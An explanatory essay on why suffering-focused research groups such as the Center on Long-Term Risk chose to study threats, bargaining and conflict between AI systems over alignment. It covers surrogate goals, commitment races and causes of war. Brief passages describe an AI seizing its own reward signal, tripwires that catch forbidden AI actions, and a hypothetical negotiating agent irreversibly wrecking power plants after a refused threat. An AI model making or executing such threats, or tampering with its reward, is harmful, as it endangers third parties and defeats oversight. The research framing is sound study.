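# Why suffering-focused researchers worked on conflict between AI systems instead of alignment

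## Suffering risks, alignment and AI conflict: the background

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. A few small research groups, the largest of them the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, exist mainly to reduce these risks, and CLR in particular expects advanced artificial intelligence to influence them greatly. Between about 2016 and 2021, these researchers came to focus on how AI systems might threaten, bargain with and fight one another. For the most part, they did not join the much larger field of alignment research, which aims to make individual AI systems do what people intend.

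### Suffering-focused ethics

The groups share a moral outlook, suffering-focused ethics. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) who made much of the early case for it, used the term in CLR's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) to cover views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. He added that most such views are pluralistic, meaning they allow that other things matter too.

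Views differ considerably on how much priority suffering should get. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describes a moderate view on which an act that increases suffering on balance is acceptable only if it also secures a much greater amount of good. Negative utilitarianism goes further and gives some suffering lexical priority, meaning that an act that avoids adding to the worst suffering is better than one that adds to it, however much happiness the second act would create. A related view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. Someone can accept this and still care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain.

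A suffering-focused view also doesn't have to judge acts by their consequences alone. The Center for Reducing Suffering, the other main group in the field, says suffering-focused views include ones built around compassion as a virtue, ones that balance a principle of reducing suffering against respect for individual autonomy, and some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) takes a fairly mild position. It holds in its *About us* that suffering, and extreme suffering above all, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and it combines this view with value pluralism and a commitment to cooperate with people who hold other values.

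### What counts as an s-risk

David Althaus and Gloor argued for prioritizing s-risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credited Brian Tomasik, who had written on astronomical future suffering in 2013, with essentially coining the term. Their original definition, which still appears in Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ*, covered events that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than has ever existed on Earth. CLR later replaced it, and the 2016 essay now defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people could do something about.

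There were two reasons for the change. First, the old definition compared suffering with all the suffering in Earth's history, so even a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches would have counted as an s-risk. That suggested CLR wanted to prevent such a future altogether, which it did not, and readers had repeatedly told the group that they found the implication off-putting. Second, if "s-risk" covers things that even people who put suffering first would not treat as a practical priority, then s-risks in general start to look unimportant.

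The new standard depends on how much suffering one expects. The more sensible reading compares the future with an event to the future without it, and asks whether the difference is large relative to all the suffering one expects. If "significant" instead meant pushing total suffering well above the forecast, a terrible event that was almost certain to happen would not qualify, because the forecast would already include it. Even on the first reading, an event can stop being an s-risk merely because one has become more worried about something else. Not everyone has adopted the new wording. The summary of *S-risks*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still measures s-risks against the suffering that has existed on Earth so far, though it adds that people often use the term for outcomes worse than human extinction.

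Extinction differs from an s-risk. If an engineered pandemic killed every human being, most people would call it the worst thing that could happen, but human suffering would end, so it would not be an s-risk unless something else went on producing suffering afterwards. An s-risk can also happen without extinction, for example if a totalitarian government made its rule permanent and spread to other planets, where its subjects lived in misery for as long as the regime lasted.

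The older term "existential risk" blurs this distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential, so extinction and a future full of misery can both qualify. In an example from Althaus and Gloor, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. With one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, humanity's potential is more or less intact, so the event is hardly an existential catastrophe, but it is still an s-risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers the two kinds of risk together partly because measures that reduce one may increase the other.

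### Where s-risks could come from

Most writers on the subject follow Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, who sorted the possibilities into incidental, agential and natural s-risks.

An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to reach a goal also causes a great deal of suffering, and the agent pursuing the goal is either indifferent or unwilling to accept a less efficient alternative. Baumann illustrates the mechanism with factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products involves miserable conditions for the animals. Baumann does not class factory farming itself as an s-risk, because the typology reserves that term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than at present. Future technology could repeat the pattern on that scale. For example, a civilisation might run enormous numbers of detailed simulations for science, prediction or entertainment,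 and these could contain minds that can suffer. Althaus and Gloor had in mind a powerful AI with no concern for suffering, which would create suffering minds for even a slight gain to its objectives.

In agential s-risks, someone causes harm on purpose, out of sadism or hatred, or to punish. Baumann also includes threats, such as one side in an escalating war threatening to bring about a worst-case outcome to force the other to yield. DiGiovanni puts conflict between AI systems in this category too, though the systems need not value harm for its own sake. They may cause it as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise. Another agential case is the near miss, an AI system whose goals are almost right in a way that could be worse than goals unrelated to human values. An AI that cares nothing about suffering has no reason to seek it out, but one trained to care about suffering might do so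 if there was an error in its training.

Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes. Wild animals on Earth go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and the same might be true on a great many other planets. If humans spread wildlife to those planets, Baumann classes the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk instead. Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the others, since there is no evidence that anything like wild animal suffering is common elsewhere in the universe. Baumann describes the examples in all three classes as informed guesses, which together may make up only a small fraction of all s-risks, with the rest still unknown.

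### Alignment work and conflict work

Alignment research tries to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because engineers do not write a modern system's goals directly. They train it by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the resulting system may pursue something they did not intend. DiGiovanni recalls a small, harmless case from 2019, when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly. A bug reversed the training signal, and the model learned to produce as many of those outputs as it could. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent and detect such errors, for example by working out what happens inside a large neural network. They mostly study the relationship between a single system and the people it answers to.

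Conflict work concerns a different relationship, between two or more AI systems, or the people using them, whose aims differ. It tries to prevent destructive fights, failed bargains and carried-out threats between them. CLR's researchers have used machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. They have also studied how AI developers might coordinate, since one company cannot settle alone how its systems and another company's systems will treat each other. Much of this work belongs to cooperative AI, a wider field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. 80,000 Hours describes the field's aim as making sure that AI systems that seem safe individually do not produce bad outcomes when they interact.

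A hypothetical case shows how solving alignment could leave the problem of conflict unsolved. Two mining companies each have an AI system negotiate for them over a seabed deposit. The first company tells its system to get the best terms it can, using threats if necessary, and to make sure the other side believes them. The second tells its system never to give in to threats, which is reasonable because a company known for giving in will receive more of them. The first system threatens to wreck the second company's power plants unless the company signs by midnight. Because a threat that can be withdrawn is easy to ignore, it hands the attack over to a program that nobody can stop. But the second system had irreversibly committed to refusing some hours earlier, so the deadline passes without a deal and the program attacks the power plants.

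Both companies are now worse off than they would have been under almost any deal, and so are the people who relied on the power plants. Yet neither system disobeyed, misread an instruction or pursued a goal of its own, so checking each one against its owner's wishes would reveal no fault.

An s-risk could arise in the same way if the companies were instead actors who control vast resources, and the power plants were whatever the other side cares about most. Althaus and Gloor pointed out that when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can extort it by threatening to cause suffering. Researchers who study war have long asked why parties who would both prefer a deal end up fighting, and DiGiovanni expects their answers to apply to highly capable AI systems as well.

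### The groups and the people

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), with Jonas Vollmer among its founders. According to CLR's *Transparency*, volunteers did all the work in the first year and there were no expenses. In 2014 it spent $28,422. FRI then became part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that had first set out to coordinate the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. Members of this movement try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. EAF handed the coordinating job to others in 2018. By the time of its *Our plans for 2019*, EAF was concentrating on s-risks from advanced AI, with FRI as its research arm.

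On 6 March 2020 FRI was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and EAF stopped using its own brand. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose", and that "institute", a legally protected term in Britain, did not suit such a small research group. It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity. By then the staff had moved to London. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025. For the period before 2020, "FRI", "EAF" and "CLR" mostly refer to the same people.

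The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a separate organisation that Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. It covers more topics than CLR, including moral philosophy, political institutions and space settlement as well as AI. The two groups are still close, since Baumann sits on CLR's board of trustees and Tomasik advises both.

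Baumann was a quantitative trader before turning to s-risks, and did research on cooperative AI at University College London. Gloor wrote mainly on values and priorities, including a 2017 paper with Kaj Sotala on whether superintelligent AI would cause astronomical suffering or prevent it. Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton did most of the more technical work on bargaining. According to the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld was a researcher there from 2016 to 2018 and is now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he helps run a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. Clifton wrote CLR's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, became its research director around the time it moved to London, and was executive director until January 2025. Stefan Torges worked on governance, and in 2021 published an analysis of the coordination problems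 that AI developers would face in preventing conflict between their systems. Clifton and Torges are now CLR trustees.

The organisations focused on suffering risks were very small. In late 2020, near the height of the period when conflict work was its top priority, the Center on Long-Term Risk had about ten full-time-equivalent staff, including people who made grants or ran the organisation. The Center for Reducing Suffering reported about three in late 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing suffering risks.

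With so few people, the choice of what to work on mattered a great deal. Effective altruists usually compare problems by multiplying three factors: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much of the problem additional effort would solve), and neglectedness (how little effort the problem receives now and is likely to receive). The definition of an s-risk covers only part of importance, so an event can qualify even if nobody has any idea how to prevent it.

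## How the groups came to put bargaining and threats first, 2016 to 2021

In June 2016, FRI, as CLR was then called, published proposals for suffering-focused AI safety. Conflict between AI systems was a small part of them, but by the end of 2019 it was the group's main subject. The change came gradually, through a report, a journal article, several blog posts, a comment on one of those posts, and two annual plans.

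### Fail-safe measures, 2016 and 2017

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) began by listing what would have to go right for AI to bring about an excellent future. The right people would have to build the first AI that could dominate its competitors, and know which values to give it and how. They might also need a correct decision theory (a theory of how an agent should choose) and protection against failures that are hard to foresee. Other researchers were already working on this. Gloor proposed that people concerned mainly with suffering should instead identify the futures they least wanted and try to avoid them, which he expected to be easier. He particularly recommended fail-safe measures, which would make the outcome less bad if control of an AI failed.

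Gloor explained that FRI had not concentrated on such measures before because it had focused too much on whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for people trying to reduce suffering. He now thought this question mattered less, because AI safety covers many kinds of work and suffering reducers could pick out the ones that helped.

Some of the bad outcomes Gloor listed involved an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted. The makers might want to punish a group they hated, or to give every living person a galaxy to rule without restrictions. Others were near misses. An AI that had escaped control altogether might cause suffering by building huge numbers of worker minds that could suffer, running simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals, or going to war. Gloor had in mind a remote war, in which AIs spreading through space meet AIs from other civilisations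 and fight over resources there.

Gloor noticed that in all three cases the AI would cause suffering as a by-product of whatever it built for other reasons. This led him to compare two imaginary AIs. The first AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so workers and simulations compete with paperclips for resources. The second AI's goal is only to protect a single paperclip. That takes few resources, which leaves a vast surplus for defence and research, with whatever suffering those involve. Gloor therefore thought the second AI might be worse. He suspected that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain as much reward as possible, could produce something similar, since a very capable system might take over its own reward signal and then only need to guard it.

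He therefore recommended safety work on reinforcement learning systems and research on backup goals, which would be simpler and less ambitious than an AI's main goal and would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. For early experiments he suggested harmless "dummy goals", so that a system would do less damage if it unexpectedly became very powerful during a test. None of these suggestions dealt specifically with war between AIs.

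A year later the priorities had shifted slightly, but conflict was still near the bottom. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) recommended general alignment work first, reasoning that most people's values oppose vast suffering and an AI aligned with those values would oppose it too. They ranked fail-safe methods second. They listed extortion as one of four reasons an AI might mistreat simulated minds, and in one sentence near the end they suggested that economics, game theory or decision theory might help to prevent extortion.

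They did, however, point out a problem with their own fail-safe proposal. If an AI's backup goal is to reduce suffering, other powerful AIs could coerce it by creating suffering until it does what they want, so the safeguard would give them a reason to cause the suffering it was meant to prevent.

### Surrogate goals and worst-case AI safety, 2016 to 2018

Work on threats had already started inside FRI. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in 2016 but did not publish it. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. In late 2017, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* named the idea and explained it publicly for the first time.

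In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She decides that from now on she will care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob believes her, he may threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, so Bob can still extort money from her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her. Baumann thought humans would find it hard to change their goals like this, but that designers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system.

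The post won $2,000 in a competition for alignment research. The organisers praised it in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* as a way of adding failsafes to an AI's goals, so surrogate goals still looked like another item on the 2016 list.

In 2018 Gloor returned to the question of whether alignment work was good from a suffering-focused point of view, and concluded that it probably was. An AI with compassionate values would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating minds that suffer, but alignment work also carried the danger of near misses. He expected the work to be roughly neutral or slightly good if the people doing it paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and very good if they paid a lot. He also thought that research on bargaining and decision theory could be highly effective, though he mentioned it alongside several other options, such as making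 AI systems easier to correct and improving AI policy. Extortion complicated the case for alignment, he argued, because a threat against human values is only worth making if some powerful agent holds those values.

Baumann gave conflict a much larger role in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, which is undated but probably appeared in 2018. Worst-case AI safety was Baumann's name for technical work on preventing s-risks, and it had two aims. One was to stop advanced AI from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to other ends, which had been Gloor's main concern in 2016. The other was to stop escalating conflicts, whether among AI systems or between AI systems and humans, from ending very badly. This meant giving other agents no reason to extort an AI by causing harm, and making sure the AI did not make illegitimate threats of its own, or at least did not carry them out. Baumann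 distinguished all this from fail-safe work, which matters only when alignment fails, because even a perfectly aligned AI could need a surrogate goal.

One reader objected in a comment that a single method can serve many purposes, as when Google uses the same algorithms to answer very different searches, so alignment research might turn out to be the best way of reducing s-risks too. Gloor replied that complete overlap was very unlikely. He also said he now found most of his own ideas from 2016 inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. For similar reasons, he disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, including hard-coded rules against creating suffering, neural networks trained to detect actions that would cause it, and tripwires, which tempt an AI to do something forbidden and shut it down if it tries. He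 tentatively favoured more research on bargaining, threats, surrogate goals and the decision theory behind them, as well as on ways of using AI to do something decisive for safety before anyone had fully specified human values.

Gloor did not elaborate on what made the older ideas clumsy, but Baumann had identified one weakness in the same list. If a safeguard gets in the way of an AI's goal, the AI has a reason to remove it. An agent that expects threats, by contrast, has its own reason to want a surrogate goal.

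### Why threats seemed especially dangerous

An AI that is indifferent to suffering causes only as much of it as its goals require. But if it wants something from an agent that does care about suffering, it has a reason to find out what that agent most wants to avoid and to prepare to do it. A bigger threat may also put more pressure on the target. So an AI could end up making the same plans as a sadist without being cruel.

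Most of the suffering would come from threats that fail. If the target gives in, it loses resources, but the threatener has no need to carry out the threat. A threatener whose target refuses must either back down, which makes its next threat less believable, or do what it threatened. If it has bound itself in advance, as the mining company's system did, it cannot back down. The expected suffering from threats therefore depends on how often agents make them, how often targets refuse, how often threateners then follow through, and how much harm they do. Research on bargaining might reduce any of these.

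Baumann raised an obvious objection in *Research priorities for preventing threats*. If two agents could predict each other perfectly, it is hard to see why either would ever carry out a threat. A threatener that foresaw surrender would never have to act, and one that foresaw refusal would have no reason to make the threat. A reader replied that an agent could commit to making the threat whatever the other side had decided, and make this believable by never inspecting the other side's program. The target could commit to refusing in the same way. Neither would then use its ability to predict the other.

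### The plans, the workshops and the agenda

At the end of 2018, the main research aims of the Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's parent organisation, still included both preventing conflicts involving AI systems and understanding how different approaches to alignment might fail. For 2019 it planned research on decision theory and bargaining, on fail-safe measures, and on macrostrategy, which concerns the largest questions about how the future might go. It listed surrogate goals under fail-safe measures, although Baumann's distinction would not always class them that way. It also admitted that it should have given more priority to publishing a research agenda.

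The group held three workshops in 2019 while it worked on its research agenda. In March, junior researchers met in Berlin for two days. In May, 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy met in the San Francisco Bay Area, including some from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In November, a mix of junior and more experienced people met near London for three days. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* says that these meetings improved the staff's priorities and helped them develop the agenda, but it does not explain which arguments changed anyone's mind.

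Relations with the rest of the effective altruism movement may have mattered too. Until 2018, people focused on s-risks and people focused on extinction had rarely worked together. After asking for feedback, the group decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. Conflict between AI systems was a convenient subject because hardly anyone wants it, whatever they believe about suffering. Clifton said at the time that the agenda's topics were especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. In 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to effective altruism, gave the parent organisation $1 million over two years.

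In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had "mainly" worked on s-risks from conflict that year. In the preface to its new agenda, it made the strongest claim so far, ranking these risks "among the most important, tractable, and neglected". It said that threats against altruistic values by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Strategic threats had endangered civilisation before, most obviously in the Cold War, and they might become far more damaging with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

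Clifton's (2020) agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covers more than threats. Clifton wanted to prevent "cooperation failures", which include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each party may have a reason not to. Clifton counted carried-out threats as cooperation failures because they hurt the threatener as well as the target. Causing harm takes resources and can invite retaliation.

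Much of the theory came from the study of war. Clifton used an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, shown here with illustrative numbers. Two countries each value a territory at 100. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. On average, fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If both trust a simulator that predicts wars accurately, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Their average gains are then 60 and 40, so each is better off by the 20 it would have lost in the war. This works even though the countries can't divide the territory.

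Clifton followed the political scientist James Fearon in thinking that the most plausible reasons for rational countries to fight are that they cannot trust each other to honour a settlement, or that each has private information about its strength and a reason to mislead the other about it. Advanced AI could affect both problems, because AI systems might be able to make more credible commitments than people can, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another in detail.

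Transparency could make conflict between AI systems less likely or more likely. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who swerves loses to one who does not. Either can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so both have a reason to do it as early as possible. If both do it at once, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research the group funded, called the equivalent problem for AI systems a commitment race. Clifton noted that transparency might prevent such races, because rivals could notice dangerous commitments in time, but that it also makes the commitments more useful, because a commitment only influences a rival who can see it.

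The rest of the agenda covered how governments and AI companies could make cooperation failures less likely, how AI systems might bargain peacefully, what researchers could learn from experiments with current machine learning, how people would behave when supervising AI systems in negotiations, and which decision theories such systems should use. By 2021 Oesterheld had developed surrogate goals into a more general and formal theory of safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as their default behaviour would, whatever that default is.

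In its plans for 2020, the group named several topics that did not fit the agenda but it still considered very important, including near misses, human malevolence and the rights of digital minds. It called its list of topics a menu for researchers to choose from, and expected their ideas and motivation to determine much of what it published.

### How well supported was the ranking?

Researchers outside the group found its focus on conflict reasonable, at least for people who shared its values. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran a newsletter on the field, saw few plausible paths to s-risks. He thought an AI without morals would have little reason to make humans suffer when it could get rid of them, and he saw little reason to expect an AI that wanted to do harm. Conflict and carried-out threats seemed to him the most plausible causes of s-risks. He thought it made sense to work on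 the agenda if s-risks matter far more than extinction. Otherwise, he expected other technical safety research to do more good, because an AI that does not care about people seemed to him both more likely and easier to work on.

Shah argues by elimination but leaves out the possibility that had worried Gloor most in 2016. An indifferent AI has no use for miserable humans, but it might use billions of workers or simulated animals that happen to be able to suffer, even if nobody wants them to. Whether such minds would really suffer is very uncertain. That may be a reason to worry about them less, but it does not show that threats are the bigger problem.

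The published case for ranking bargaining and threats first contains almost no numbers. The preface uses phrases like "we believe" and "may be". In its only historical example, the Cold War, the threats were extremely dangerous, but the superpowers never carried out the worst of them. A proper comparison would have to estimate how often powerful agents will make threats, how often they will carry them out, and how much suffering will follow, and then estimate how much suffering will arise as a by-product of AIs pursuing other goals. Threateners choose a harm because it is terrible, so a single carried-out threat could be worse than anything an indifferent AI would do, but the worst threats might never be carried out, and an indifferent AI might create suffering minds every day for millions of years.

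In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann called threats one of the most plausible mechanisms for s-risks, but listed as a question for future research whether they were the most likely way for a very bad future to come about or too unlikely for that. The group may have had better arguments than it published. It circulated nine internal articles and working papers to workshop participants in 2019, and conceded that it had produced less finished writing than it had hoped. In its published work, though, the claim that threats are among the largest sources of expected suffering was a judgement. The group had explained well how threats could cause suffering, but had published very little on how much suffering they would cause.

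### The argument for conflict work

The reasons for working on conflict are scattered through these texts. Put together, they make an argument that starts from two assumptions. One is moral, that preventing severe suffering has priority. The other is the judgement that conflict involving advanced AI is among the largest sources of the suffering we can expect. These assumptions don't yet show that a suffering-focused researcher should work on conflict, because alignment research might prevent the conflicts anyway, or someone else might. The argument therefore needs five further premises:

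1. Alignment would not prevent the worst conflicts. Obedient systems could still fight, as those of the two mining companies did.
2. Alignment research already had far more people than conflict work, and, as Baumann predicted, this would continue.
3. Researchers motivated mainly by preventing extinction would give the worst outcomes too little weight, so they would not do enough conflict work on their own.
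4. Conflict work was tractable. A few people working years in advance could make it less likely that powerful AI systems would end up in catastrophic fights.
5. The suffering-focused groups had a comparative advantage in conflict work, which means that they could do it at a lower cost in other work given up than other people could.

If all this is true, these groups could prevent more suffering by studying conflict than by joining the alignment field.

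The argument depends on some premises more than others. If alignment alone would prevent catastrophic conflict, or if conflict work is intractable, conflict research can achieve little, however neglected it is. The last premise, that these groups were well suited to the work, matters less. Without it, preventing conflict between AI systems might still be an excellent use of someone's time, but the groups should have spent their money on finding and funding better people to do it.

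## Would successful alignment already prevent catastrophic conflict?

Whether alignment would prevent the worst conflicts depends partly on what "alignment" means. For CLR's researchers, an aligned system tries to do what its developers or users want. Such a system can still misjudge a rival, and the rival's owner may want something incompatible. Under a broader definition, a system is aligned only if it never does anything its owner would regret, which already includes avoiding disastrous fights.

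### Five causes of conflict

In a 2021 overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton listed five possible causes of conflict between intelligent agents that leaves everyone worse off than a deal would: private information, an inability to commit, noisy observation, incompatible commitments, and hostile or uncooperative motives. He argued that all of them except hostile motives could cause catastrophic conflict between systems that were each aligned to their owners.

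Private information can cause a war even when both sides reason perfectly. Take again two countries that dispute a territory worth 100, where the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting. Now suppose the stronger country doesn't know how much the weaker one would lose by fighting. There is a 75 per cent chance that it would lose 20, which makes fighting worth 40 − 20 = 20 to it, and a 25 per cent chance that it would lose only 5, which makes fighting worth 35. If the stronger country offers 35, it secures peace and keeps 65. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the weaker country accepts and gets 40 on average from the war when it refuses, for an overall average of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. The stronger country therefore makes the low offer, and there is a one in four chance of war, although both sides would have preferred a split of 60 to 40. A weaker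 country that would lose only 5 can't prevent the war by saying so, because one that would lose 20 would say the same thing, so it may have to fight to prove it.

An inability to commit can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the weaker country is growing and in ten years will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 40 to its rival, but fighting then will be worth only 20 − 20 = 0, so the growing country will be able to demand nearly everything. If most of the territory's value lies in the future, both would do better with a permanent even split than with a war, but the growing country cannot commit to respecting one, so its rival attacks now. Clifton's historical example is the Peloponnesian War, which some historians attribute to Sparta's need to forestall the growing power of Athens. Two AI systems whose capabilities grow at different speeds could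 be in the same position.

Noisy observation matters because agreements often hold only if each side will punish the other for cheating. If a sensor falsely detects cheating, an obedient system may punish a rival that kept the agreement. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A machine that followed its owner's retaliation policy exactly might have acted on the warning.

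The two mining companies ran into incompatible commitments. Either system's policy would have worked against a more flexible opponent.

Hostile or uncooperative motives are usually a failure of alignment, since few owners want a spiteful machine. If an owner does want one, a spiteful system is aligned with its owner, and the remedy has to be political. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now divides its research much as Clifton divided the problem. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes empirical researchers studying how undesirable personas emerge in language models and conceptual researchers looking for ways to get AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that both streams continued into 2026. According to CLR's summary of its agendas, the persona work concerns traits such as spitefulness and sadism, so it amounts to alignment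 research on a particular kind of bad motive.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the remaining causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats conflict as a distinct way for groups of AI systems to fail and lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among the factors behind it. This support is not fully independent, since Clifton has also had a role at the foundation. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems that each serve a different person will inherit those people's conflicts and act on them too quickly for any existing human procedure to settle them.

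This shows that aligned systems could fight, but not how often they would. Clifton did not address that question and assumed the chance of catastrophic conflict was high enough to worry about.

### Agreeing on how to bargain

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges thought that aligning each system separately would leave part of the problem unsolved. He compared the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. He argued that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of a peaceful outcome, because skilled bargainers can still follow incompatible rules.

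Torges illustrated this with the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In Torges's version, Stravinsky gives them the most total enjoyment, while Bach divides the enjoyment more equally. A friend who maximises the total will go to Stravinsky and a friend who cares about equality will go to Bach, so they end up apart even though both followed defensible rules. Two AI systems dividing up a territory could disagree about fairness in the same way, and if each had committed to rejecting unfair offers so that nobody could exploit it, they might go to war. Systems can also start from different assumptions about each other. If one means its threat and the other takes it for a bluff, the threat may be carried out.

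Julian Stastny and colleagues, whose results Clifton reported, found a small-scale version of this problem in machine learning. They used an algorithm that learns to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. But in a repeated game like Bach or Stravinsky, agents from separate training runs often reached outcomes that were worse for both than others available to them. People also differ in what they consider fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within a culture, but Torges considered this weak evidence, because distrust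 of strangers could explain it.

If developers left the systems to sort out their differences, the systems would have to bargain over which rule for sharing to use, since any rule favours one side. Torges expected human developers to find it easier to agree because they don't yet know which rule would favour them, but can be fairly sure that a catastrophic war would hurt them. They could agree on training environments, on procedures for high-stakes negotiations, or on written instructions for how their systems should bargain. Such an agreement would need little policing, since a developer that broke it would mostly harm itself.

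Developers still might not agree on a common standard. If one chooses first and the others see its choice, they have good reason to follow. But in a close race each may have to choose before seeing what the others have done, and if they release new systems repeatedly, each may hold out for the standard it prefers. Coordination seemed nearly certain to Torges only when one developer was clearly ahead, and the leader might then become so dominant that it had nobody left to bargain with.

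The developers could avoid the problem by building a single system together. Torges thought this was the better solution from an altruistic point of view but expected companies to prefer compatible systems, because running a joint organisation is expensive. Countries have worked together on large projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs. Torges knew of no case in which competitors had merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem.

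The best argument for treating conflict as a separate problem is that no developer can choose a compatible way of bargaining by studying its own system alone. The problem may be less pressing for today's systems than for the small agents Stastny trained from scratch, because leading language models learn from much of the same human text and may have similar ideas about what is fair. Torges expected such similarity to help but not to guarantee success, since even the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining rules if it starts from different random numbers.

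### When conflict work would make no difference

One argument is that war wastes resources, so two sufficiently rational parties should always be able to find a deal that both prefer. Conflict would then disappear as AI systems became more intelligent and better at bargaining. Clifton agreed that superintelligent agents would often find ways to cooperate. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni worked out when this would make research on conflict pointless.

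The researchers considered only "unendorsed" conflict, which results from a series of decisions that none of the systems' owners would approve after proper reflection. This excludes unjustified wars that owners simply order. Technical work on conflict can make a difference only if two conditions hold. First, some AI systems able to wage a catastrophic war would not avoid one without that work. Second, the work must achieve something alignment would not, either because aligned systems might still fight or because researchers can make misaligned systems less likely to fight.

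Optimists who expect AI systems to avoid fights by themselves have a good argument about some causes of conflict. An AI system might let a rival inspect a copy of it, which would reveal its private information and show whether it had bound itself to an agreement. But the rival would have to verify that the copy was genuine, which might be very hard to compute, and a system might be reluctant to expose itself while several others were competing for power. The ability to make commitments can also cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands add up to 120 per cent.

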